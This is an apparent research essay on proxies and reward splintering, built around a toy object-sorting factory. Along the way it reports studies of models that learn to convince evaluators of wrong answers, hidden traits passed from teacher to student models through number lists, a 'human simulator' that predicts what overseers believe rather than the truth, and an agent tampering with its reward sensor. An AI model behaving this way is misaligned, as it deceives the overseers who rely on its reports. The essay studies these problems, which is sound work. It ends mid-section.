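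Colour is both evidence and part of the target here. A feature is evidence if it changes the machine's estimate of something else that the reward depends on, and part of the target if the reward depends on the feature itself. Evidence stops mattering once the machine can directly observe what it was evidence for, but a feature that is part of the target matters regardless of what else the machine can observe. For example, a scanner reading makes colour irrelevant to the manager who sells metal, but not to the decorator who wants red cubes.

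The machine's guesses from colour are only as good as the correlation behind them. Let *p* be the share of red objects that are smooth, dark cubes, and let the remaining red objects be furred, glowing eggs. Suppose the blue objects are mixed in the same proportion, so that a share *p* are ordinary bleggs and the rest are smooth, dark cubes. A machine that knows *p* and sees only colour expects these rewards:

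red object: 2*p* − 1; blue object: 2 − 2*p*.

| *p* | Expected reward, red | Expected reward, blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Once more than a quarter of the objects are mixed, a machine that accounts for the change scores blue objects above red ones even from a partial view. A machine that still relies on the training correlation scores every red object as 1 until it gets a full view, when the score of a red egg drops to −1. By the supervisor's standard, the full view makes this machine's scores worse, and a trainer who tested it only on partial views would have found nothing wrong.

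### The tank story

The best-known example of a proxy in machine learning is probably a legend. In the version Yudkowsky told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

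Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source for the tank story. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network separates American tanks from Russian ones, and in another, real tanks from plywood ones. Depending on the version, it actually learned the clouds, the angle of the shadows, the trees or how the film was developed. Gwern traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s, and concludes that the failure probably never happened. The researchers had assembled their training photographs in a way that avoided the problem. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, has been retold without the detail that its makers trained a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

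The reasoning in the tank story is sound even if the events are invented. Test photographs held back from the same days would have the same flaw, and networks do use such cues when researchers plant them. But an invented story is no evidence of how often a network learns the weather by accident without its makers noticing, and Gwern thinks the story exaggerates the danger. The weather is also an easy proxy to catch, since anyone who laid out the two piles of photographs could have seen the difference.

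### Patterns that people cannot see

That inspection would miss other proxies. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew they could make a network confidently misclassify a photograph it had previously classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. They called such images adversarial examples, and many regarded them as a quirk of the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

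Their definitions use the label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*), the value of a feature in image *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps on ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make it disagree with the label.

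To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

- they took a photograph, such as one of a dog, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes;
- they picked a class, such as "cat", and adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary network answered "cat";
- they labelled the picture "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog;
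- they trained a new network on a whole set of these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the new class at random. In another, they used a fixed scheme, in which every dog might become a cat and every cat a horse. They repeated both versions with larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
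|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by a scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed scheme is the stronger test because its visible features consistently point to the wrong class. A network that relied on ears and tails would learn to call dogs cats and would get nearly every normal photograph wrong. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information about the new class leaks into the altered pictures in the random scheme, but that learning from visible features in the fixed scheme would reduce accuracy. So the invisible patterns do predict the class, and networks learn them even when visible features are available and point to a different class.

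Not every adversarial example reveals a pattern of this kind. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that carry no useful feature, and a network trained on them learns nothing that transfers to normal photographs. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million random points, yet they could still find points that it got wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack many features into a limited number of units. These disputes concern where adversarial examples come from in general and don't overturn the 43.7% result.

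Imperceptibility is also a matter of degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or they can't take in fine patterns spread over a whole image. It also cites a study in which people could guess, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes later work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained networks to resist small changes and then looked for somewhat larger changes that still fooled them. These larger changes also altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, although they were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

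Adversarial training makes networks resistant in this way. It repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to give the original answer despite it. This lets a trainer rule out a whole class of imperceptible features without identifying any of them. In the factory, the trainer could require the machine to keep the same label when the light from an object changes by less than the eye can detect. The machine then couldn't use the faint glow of a blegg under bright lamps, even if the factory sold bleggs as night lights and needed the machine to detect that glow.

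### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The invisible patterns in photographs belonged to the things being labelled, but a model can also pick up something about the labeller, as Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in "Subliminal Learning" in July 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. According to a summary by Gisler, He and Qiu in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the model did before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

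A person checking the data would see correctly formatted numbers. The student would reproduce them if it learned narrow habits about which digits to write. It would also reproduce them if it learned a preference for owls, because the teacher's own preference for owls had shifted the numbers it wrote. Training rewarded the student only for matching the numbers, so the preference is a proxy for the habits.

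In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. The instruction to love an animal moves the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training on the numbers moves the student's activations in a similar direction. When they undid the student's movement along that direction, more than half of the new behaviour disappeared. For four of 16 animals, adding the direction to the untrained model's activations never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to the student. On their account, the effect is strongest between copies of one model because another model represents owls by a different direction, which has different side effects on its numbers.

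Some of the signal lies in simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. In small models from the Pythia family, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, but in another family, OLMo, they passed on only 5% to 36%. A supervisor could count the numbers but would not connect the counts with elephants, so the supervisor can perceive this feature without knowing what it means.

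Tang and colleagues found that teacher and student don't have to start from the same model, although early reports suggested they did. The effect shrinks quickly when their starting models differ. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student favours the animal more than every comparison student whose numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

| What the two Pythia models share | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
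|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The way the student trains matters at least as much. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. A student trained with its usual opening instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

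Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirm part of this but dispute the conclusion. They trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student trained on all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 add-on did so 87% of the time. But other restrictions on the student, such as a penalty on large changes, also strengthened the effect, and so did using more distinct lists. Training all the weights also passed on the preference when there was far more data. They attribute the effect of restrictions to a bias towards simple solutions. A restricted student can't learn thousands of separate patterns in the digits, but a single shift towards cats accounts for many of them at once. If that is right, a precaution against overfitting can make this kind of proxy more likely.

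The effect also occurs with training data other than numbers and traits other than favourite animals. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences about other subjects and discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences instead criticised dolphins, the difference was 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions, which raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

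All of this applies to models that learn from other models. There is no sign that a person who loves owls passes on that preference by labelling rubes, and if Blank and colleagues' explanation is correct, there is no reason to expect it, because a person shares no weights with the learner. But the language models that developers use as raters are often closely related to the model in training. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers test the labelling model itself for unwanted traits and keep track of which data it produced, since reading the labels won't reveal the problem.

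### Predicting what the supervisor would say

The manager wants to know what an object is, but even an honest and careful label is only evidence of that, because it records the supervisor's opinion. A classifier can therefore match all her labels by learning to predict her opinion, including when she is wrong.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described this problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict in detail what will happen there. If a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera, the system might know that the diamond was gone even though the video looked fine. To ask the system what it knows, its owners train a reporter, an extra part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions in plain language. They train the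 reporter on cases where people are confident of the right answer.

A direct reporter would translate the system's internal information into an answer. A human simulator would predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. If people are right in every training case, both reporters score perfectly in training. They give different answers when the thief puts up the picture, which is when the owners most need the correct one.

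If the supervisor sometimes mislabels training examples, a human simulator, which predicts her labels, fits them better than a model that predicts the truth. Suppose she labels 1,000 objects, and a forger has fooled her with 20 of them by painting vanadium eggs and filing them into cubes. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the truthful model matches 980, and training counts its correct answers on the other 20 as errors.

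More labels make this worse. A learner might look for the shortest description of the labels, counting both a rule and a list of its exceptions. Listing 20 exceptions among 1,000 objects takes about 140 bits, so the learner chooses a model of the supervisor over a model of the truth if it is less than 140 bits longer. That is about the length of 18 typed characters, and no model of a person is so short. With a million objects and the same rate of forgery, the limit rises to about 140,000 bits. This applies only if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If she mislabels objects at random, a model of her can't predict those mistakes and has no advantage.

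The manager could scan the 1,000 objects and correct the 20 labels. Both models would then fit the labels perfectly, provided that the simulator now predicts what the supervisor says when she uses a scanner. They would still disagree on a forgery that fools the scanner. Better checks leave fewer objects on which the models disagree, and that may be enough for a factory.

Matching the supervisor's labels on ordinary objects is less likely to be enough if the machine searches for objects that score well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unselected objects are forgeries, and the forgeries look more like rubes than real rubes do. If the machine picks the ten objects that the supervisor would most confidently call rubes, all ten may be forgeries. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point about a judge of whether an action "looks good". A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary cases is not necessarily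 a safe guide for an enormous search through unusual ones.

The most common reply is that the direct reporter should be easier to learn. The system already represents where the diamond is, so a direct reporter only has to read that off, whereas a simulator also needs a model of a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that reading it off may be hard. The system might represent the world in terms so unlike ours that they require a long translation, and it might already contain a model of people because it needs one to predict what they do. I find this answer stronger for language models than for a vault guard, because language models are trained extensively on human text to predict what people would say.

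Experiments so far give some support to each side. In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones. The strong models were usually more accurate than the weak ones, so they had not simply copied the weak models' mistakes. They gained much less when the task was to predict which chat answer people would prefer. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a weak model's, because the training text is full of them. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple probes of the models' activations could still recover much of the truth, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. That is encouraging, but the models had learned their mistakes recently and from an obvious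 cue. A probe may also do worse when the labels match a strong feature of style, as in the contests between text features.

Training a model on human approval can reward it for exploiting evaluators' mistakes as well as predicting them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way and asked people to check the models' answers, with a few minutes for each. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and about 18 points more often on programming problems.

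Wen and a different group of colleagues then tried to do without the supervisor in "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" (2025). In their method, a model labels the examples itself, searching for a set of labels that predict one another well and don't contradict each other. On several tasks, including judging whether claims are true, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones. A forger who fools people has no influence on these labels. But the method settles on whatever distinction is already salient to the model, so it would miss a trainer's personal preference for poems about the sun, to use the researchers' example.

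## Features that come into view only after training

Fine patterns in photographs and traces of a teacher's favourite animal are hard for people to see, but they are in the learner's data from the start. The metal in the factory is a new feature, which neither the supervisor nor the learner represented during training. It comes into view only later, when somebody installs a scanner, and the learner then has to reinterpret its old goal for objects it can also tell apart by their metal.

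*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model can describe, and a goal written in one ontology may have no clear meaning in another. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a definition of its goal.

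De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and look up the value there. He tested it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A program searched for the translation that let each model predict the other as well as possible, and found this one:

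| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only position 5 corresponds to the old right-hand end, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end, the new position 4 would have a value of 1 and position 3 a value of about 0.5.

This method always gives an answer, which is a drawback in the factory. It translates a red, smooth, dark cube with vanadium inside into "rube" and gives it a rube's full value. That is fine for the decorator who buys red cubes but wrong for the manager who sells metal, and nothing in the method would alert the manager. Armstrong's account also translates the new model into the old one, but it adds a check for other ways of extending the goal that fit the training data just as well.

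### Models and refinements

Armstrong describes a model by three things, *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}:

- *F* is the set of features;
- *E* is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, each described by the values of its features;
- *Q* is a probability distribution, which says how likely some features are given others.

Each environment here is a single object. In the supervisor's model, *F* contains only colour, *E* contains red and blue objects, and *Q* gives red a probability of 0.6 if the batch has 60 rubes and 40 bleggs. In a model of an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary conditions, and the gas law gives the probabilities. The definition includes *E* because most models fail in some environments, as the gas law does at high pressure.

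A model *M*′ = {*F*′, *E*′, *Q*′} is a refinement of *M* if it covers everything that *M* covered and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers" precise, Armstrong uses a map *q* from the new environments back to the old ones. The map may leave out some new environments, such as green cones, which have no counterpart in a model of red and blue objects. Call the ones it does use *E*′₀. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart there. The map also carries the new probabilities back, so that we can compare them with the old ones:

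*Q*₀(*A* given *B*) = *Q*′(*q*⁻¹(*A*) given *q*⁻¹(*B*)),

where *q*⁻¹(*A*) means all the new environments that *q* sends into *A*.

Suppose the new model adds shape to colour. Then *q* drops the shape, so it maps both a red cube and a red egg to "red". In training, red cubes have a probability of 0.6 and red eggs 0. Adding these gives red a probability of 0.6, which matches the supervisor's model. The new model loses nothing and can also predict shape from colour, so it is a refinement.

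### Rewriting the reward

A reward defined on the old features has to be rewritten for the new ones. Armstrong calls *R*′ a refactoring of the old reward *R* if

*R*′(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every *e* in *E*′₀.

In other words, the new reward must give each translated object the value it had before. Let *R* be "count the red objects", which is worth 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and let the new model contain all four visible features. Consider the reward

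*R*′ = *α* × red + *β* × smooth + *γ* × cube + *δ* × dark,

where each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary rube has all four features, so it scores *α* + *β* + *γ* + *δ*. An ordinary blegg has none and scores 0. *R*′ therefore matches the old reward on both whenever the four weights add up to 1. That is one condition on four numbers, so three of them can take any value, including negative ones. Some refactorings are not sums at all. For example, red × cube, which counts objects that are both, also gives 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg.

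The choice of refactoring doesn't affect sorting while the belt carries only ordinary objects, because each object's score is the same under every refactoring. But a red, furred, dark cube scores *α* + *γ* + *δ*, which equals 1 − *β*. A machine that counts red objects gives it 1, one that counts smooth objects gives it 0, and one that weights the four features equally gives it 0.75.

This argument depends on which objects belong to *E*′₀. If the set includes everything the supervisor's model would describe as red or blue, then it includes the red egg, and *R*′ has to give the red egg a value of 1. "Count the cubes" is then no longer a refactoring, and the only one left is the reward that depends only on colour, which is de Blanc's translation. Armstrong's examples work only if *E*′₀ is limited to objects that could occur in training. The choice between the two sets reflects a disagreement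 about whether the supervisor's label "rube" already covered every red object, including ones she had never met, or only the kinds of object on her belt.

### Natural refactorings and splintering

Armstrong shows that splintering would be constant if we said that a refinement splinters a reward whenever two refactorings disagree about some object that can occur. Suppose the factory has a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and one more ordinary rube arrives. "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except that one" both match the old reward on everything seen so far, but they disagree about the new rube.

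He therefore considers only natural refactorings, which are simple to state and stay close to the old reward on the old environments. A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has several natural refactorings that differ noticeably in the new environments. "All red objects except that one" isn't simple, so an ordinary rube no longer causes splintering. A furred rube still does, because "red" and "smooth" are equally simple and it is red but not smooth.

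Many new features cause no splintering. Suppose a better camera separates reddish purple from red and bluish purple from blue. Suppose also that every smooth, dark cube is red or reddish purple, and every furred, glowing egg is blue or bluish purple. Counting the red and reddish purple objects then gives the same answer as counting the cubes, so the extra detail doesn't require the learner to make a new decision.

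Whether features diverge "noticeably" also depends on how the difference is measured. In a batch of a billion ordinary rubes and one furred one, the number of red objects and the number of smooth objects differ by one part in a billion. For the furred rube alone, those numbers are 1 and 0. A factory that sells rubes by the tonne may care only about the totals, but individual cases also matter if the objects are patients and the label "rube" means "operate". Armstrong allows for this by treating splintering as a matter of degree.

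### Noticing the metal

Colour and metal always matched in training, but in the wider environment they often don't. Once the learner's model includes the metal, the learner can re-examine the training batch of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs. "Count the red objects" and "count the objects with palladium" both give 60. Both are simple, so both are natural refactorings.

Now suppose the learner receives 1,000 new objects. Of these, 600 look like rubes, but 100 of those contain vanadium. The other 400 look like bleggs, but 100 of those contain palladium. In all, 600 objects are red and 600 contain palladium, so the two rewards still give the same total, even though they differ on 200 objects. The learner has to compare the rewards object by object to find out that the old goal has splintered.

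The learner doesn't need to know which features the supervisor had in mind. Armstrong imagines two agents that each represent two of the visible features, with no feature in common. Both sort every training object correctly, and once both adopt the fuller model, they agree on whether the old categories have a natural extension. Each agent needs only the labels and a way to describe the training objects in the fuller model's terms.

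Armstrong's later post *Reward splintering for AI design* shows how this might happen. An AI system talks to people one at a time, and its reward depends on whether each person clicks afterward to say they were happy or disappointed. The system then adds a feature for whether the person smiled, goes back through its data and finds that smiles match happy clicks almost perfectly. The rewarded feature has now splintered, since either clicks or smiles could be the goal, but the reward has not, because whatever raises one raises the other in all the data so far. The reward splinters once the system meets people who smile but leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

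This example assumes that the stored data contain the smiles. In the factory, the learner recorded colour, shape, texture and glow, and nobody can determine the metal from those records. Someone would have to scan the original objects, if the factory still has them, or find another record that depends on the metal, such as what the refinery paid for each batch. Scanning a sample may be enough. If six of the 60 training rubes had contained vanadium, the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones all contained palladium would be about 1%.

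The scan can also mislead. Suppose three of the 60 training rubes contained vanadium. The supervisor labelled them "rube", so "count the objects with palladium" disagrees with three of her labels. A learner that requires a perfect match will drop the metal from its list of candidates and report no splintering. That would be wrong, because the supervisor couldn't see the metal and her labels don't record any decision about it. The same learner would have flagged the ambiguity if the metal had matched every label.

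A less strict standard reduces this risk. *Reward splintering for AI design* scores each candidate reward by its distance from the labelled rewards and by its complexity, so a simple candidate can be kept despite a few errors. To detect splintering, the learner works out how much it could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately and averages the results, weighting each candidate by how well it fits. It then compares this average with the most it could achieve by pursuing the weighted mixture of candidates. A gap above some threshold means that the candidates now conflict.

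For example, suppose "red" and "palladium" have equal weight and a machine picks one object for the rube bin. If it can choose only between a red cube with vanadium and a blue egg with palladium, it can score 1 on each candidate reward pursued alone, for an average of 1, but only 0.5 on the mixture, so the gap is 0.5. If an ordinary rube is also available, picking it satisfies both candidates and the gap is 0. The measure is therefore more useful for a machine that can choose what to work on than for one that has to put every object in a bin, because the second machine can't skip the red cube with vanadium.

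### Comparing with the original training environment

Combining several small changes can be unsafe even when each one extends the learner's goal in the only natural way. Armstrong gives an example with two sets of features (colour alone, or colour and shape) and two environments (training, where all red objects are cubes, and a general one, where colour and shape vary independently).

| Change | Natural refactorings of "count the red objects" |
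|---|---|
| From colour in training to colour in general | count the red objects |
| From colour in general to colour and shape in general | count the red objects |
| From colour in training to colour and shape in general, directly | count the red objects, or count the cubes |

The two changes in the upper rows lead to the same model as the direct change in the bottom row, but the ambiguity appears only in the bottom row. Natural refactoring is therefore not transitive. A learner that represents only colour has just one simple way to extend its goal to the general environment, so it calls every red object a rube, including red eggs. When it later learns to represent shape, its reward already covers red eggs, so "count the cubes" contradicts that reward and is no longer a candidate.

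In this example, the label for red eggs came from the learner's own earlier extension, not from a person. The learner made that extension when it couldn't detect that there was a choice to make. Armstrong concludes that a learner whose reward comes from a training environment should look for splintering directly from a model of that environment, rather than from its later extensions. A factory that updates its sorting machine every year would therefore have to keep the original training data, and keep the supervisor's labels separate from the machine's. If a person who could see the shapes had checked some of the machine's decisions along the way, those checks should count as new evidence.

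### What makes an extension simple

The definition of splintering relies heavily on the word "simple", and Armstrong calls his own terms "weaselly". The word has to exclude grue-like rewards, which match every past label and then change for no reason, but still allow "red" and "palladium". What counts as simple also depends on how features are recorded, and Armstrong notes that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is the temperature or the divergence from standard temperatures.

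Suppose that instead of naming the metal, the scanner prints "normal" when an object contains the metal that objects of its colour contained in training, and "abnormal" when it doesn't. Anyone who can see the object can still work out which metal it contains. But the learner now has to express "contains palladium" as "red and normal, or blue and abnormal". The simple candidates are "red" and "red and normal". They disagree about red cubes with vanadium, so the learner would still notice a problem there. Both give 0 for a blue egg with palladium, so the learner would send those eggs to the blegg bin without asking anyone, and the manager would lose the palladium.

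Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Armstrong that the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world almost always contains a chain length absent from the training data. The data are therefore consistent with a person wanting a high bank balance now but a low one once the chain passes a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering in this broad sense happens constantly, but said that the set of useful and acceptable extensions is much smaller. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it.

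Filan then compared the length of the blockchain with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Each can be described as one new feature, but only the loss of consciousness matters. Armstrong accepted that people use human judgement to tell them apart. This is a serious limitation, because the definition is supposed to help a machine that may not share that judgement. He also said his formalism is general enough to produce toy examples where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails, and he wasn't sure it was useful except as a tool for thinking. He expected experiments to settle that.

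### A changed environment and a changed model

A commenter on Armstrong's original post, apparently Koen Holtman, thought that it conflated two events. When a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs receives a photograph of a white cat, it is outside its training distribution, but its features and probabilities have not changed. The commenter suggested that the input takes the classifier out of its training distribution, whereas a learning system causes its own splintering when it updates its model. Alternatively, splintering could have both causes.

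Armstrong asked why it mattered whether the environment or the model had changed, since ideas for handling one case might apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. An engineer can guard against a changed environment by improving the environment or helping the machine detect the change. Guarding against a changed model requires altering the learning system so that dangerous updates become less likely. The two agreed that once the machine is in trouble, the options, such as switching it off, are much the same in both cases, although Armstrong was more interested in what the machine could do for itself without being switched off. He later said on the AXRP podcast that the cases lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a change in the basic picture of the world.

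Armstrong's definition covers both, because *E* can grow while *F* stays the same. But the commenter is right that they need different detectors. If red eggs start to arrive, a program that compares each object with the training objects can flag them. If a supplier starts sending red, smooth, dark cubes filled with vanadium, the same program won't flag them, because they look exactly like the training rubes and only a change in the model reveals the difference.

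The commenter also pointed out that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes, and that any learning system can be described as having fixed features if every change counts as a change in probabilities. Armstrong had already given a reason not to describe learning that way. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between programs. It does the same after every observation, so nothing in its calculations would show that this shift might affect its goal.

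*Reward splintering for AI design* adds the machine's own growing power as a further cause. Suppose an AI police officer earns rewards for enforcing the law. During training, the law is fixed, so the officer can't gain anything by treating it as something that can change. If the officer later becomes able to influence the law, "enforce the law" could mean enforcing the laws it was trained on or whatever laws it has helped to bring about.

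### Tying the reward to sensors

One way to prevent splintering is to define the reward only on features that every later model is sure to keep. The commenter proposed sensor readings and motor commands. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops this idea for an agent whose world model may be almost impossible to interpret. The designer writes one function that extracts the sensor readings from the real situation and another that extracts the corresponding readings from the agent's model. The model is acceptable if the two sets of readings agree closely for every situation and action, and the reward depends only on those readings.

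This requirement goes beyond matching the data the agent has collected. A giant table of past observations would match all of them and still be useless for new actions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* therefore relies on the learning system to favor compact models, so simplicity matters here too.

Stability also has a drawback. If the sorting machine's reward depends on its colour camera, a new scanner can never disrupt that reward, but the machine will keep putting vanadium cubes in the rube bin. The same paper describes an agent rewarded according to a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent can increase its reward by making more paperclips, but also by tampering with the sensor or the computer that receives its signal. De Blanc had rejected rewards based on an agent's inputs for a similar reason, because people care about changes in the world and the inputs are only a proxy for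 them.

Armstrong would instead have the machine represent both the real property and the detector's reading for each of the factory's five features, for ten features in total. In training, each reading matches its property. Once the machine's model includes situations where they differ, the reward splinters between "real rubes" and "objects my detector calls rubes", and the machine has a reason to check which one people meant. If the reward were tied to the sensor, the same discovery would only give the machine an easier way to score.

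### Features that never enter the model

Every check in this account starts only when a feature enters the model. Without a scanner, the machine keeps sorting vanadium cubes as rubes, and its goal never appears to splinter. The commenter made a similar point about uncertainty measures in general, saying that they prevent many failures but that nobody should expect them to catch every unknown danger in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. That is true of a feature the model represents badly, but the model doesn't represent the metal at all until the scanner is installed.

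More training won't necessarily add a missing feature to a model. A refined model has to be at least as good as the old one by some standard, and for a machine that standard is usually how well it predicts its own observations. A smile helps to predict a click, so adding smiles to the model improves its predictions. But if palladium and vanadium rubes look the same, and nothing the camera records later depends on the metal, then adding the metal improves none of them. The manager could lose money on every vanadium rube while the machine perfectly predicted what the camera records. To learn the difference, the machine would need access to the scanner, or at least the sales figures.

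## How much weight a new feature should get

Suppose the factory installs a scanner, and the sorting machine finds vanadium inside a red, smooth, dark cube. The machine can detect that its old category has split, but none of its labels determines which bin the cube belongs in. The cube is already on the belt, so the machine has to do something with it, and whatever it does gives the metal some weight, even if that weight is zero.

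It could follow any of four rules:

- ignore the metal and sort by the old features;
- assign a probability to each hypothesis about the intended feature, and choose the bin with the best average result;
- choose the bin whose worst possible result is least bad;
- keep the metal as it was in training, by avoiding situations in which red objects contain vanadium.

### One cube, two bins and a question

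Suppose the manager cares about colour with probability *p* and about metal with probability 1 − *p*. If the metal matters, putting a vanadium cube in the rube bin may spoil a whole batch of palladium, so that mistake loses 9 points. Putting a red cube in the blegg bin by mistake only means a lost ornament, so it loses 1 point. A correct choice earns 1 point. The machine can also ask the manager, which loses 0.5 points but then lets it sort the cube correctly.

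| Choice | If colour matters | If metal matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube bin | 1 | −9 | 10*p* − 9 |
| Blegg bin | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2*p* |
| Ask first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking gives the best average result when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95. Below that range, the machine should use the blegg bin without asking, and above it, the rube bin.

If the manager is unavailable, averaging favors the blegg bin until *p* passes 5/6, or about 0.83, and the rube bin after that. The worst-case rule always favors the blegg bin, because the worst result there is −1, compared with −9 in the rube bin. At *p* = 0.96, the rube bin averages 0.6 and the blegg bin −0.92, so following the worst-case rule gives up an average of 1.52 per cube to avoid a 4% chance of losing 9. If the manager is available, the worst-case rule favors asking at every value of *p*, and would do so until a question reduced the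 result by 2.

One answer can also cover many cubes. If the next thousand objects include 100 red cubes with vanadium, asking once about all of them carries a penalty of 0.005 per cube. At that penalty, asking has the best average for any *p* between 0.0025 and 0.9995. The choice among the other rules matters most when the machine has to act before anyone can reply.

### Ignoring and averaging

A classifier should ignore most new features. The scanner that detects the metal may also measure each cube's weight to a hundredth of a gram and find traces of dust from the mine, and a machine that reconsidered its goal after every such reading would sort few cubes. Ignoring new features also makes the machine predictable. But always ignoring them amounts to setting *p* to 1, even when there is little reason to. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the machine loses 4 per cube on average, whereas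 putting the cubes in the blegg bin would break even.

Averaging takes account of how much a mistake would lose. If wrongly putting a cube in the rube bin meant a loss of only 1, the machine would switch bins at *p* = 0.5. The possible loss of 9 raises the threshold to 0.83. If the probabilities are right, no rule earns more on average over many separate decisions.

However, if the machine is wrong about the metal, it is wrong about all 100 vanadium cubes. At *p* = 0.96 it has a 96% chance of gaining 100 and a 4% chance of losing 900, and sorting more cubes raises both amounts without changing the odds. Averaging also requires a value for *p*. The training labels fit both hypotheses equally well, so any difference in their probabilities has to come from somewhere else, such as a preference for simple rules or knowledge of how the trainer chose the reward.

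### Treating a written reward as evidence

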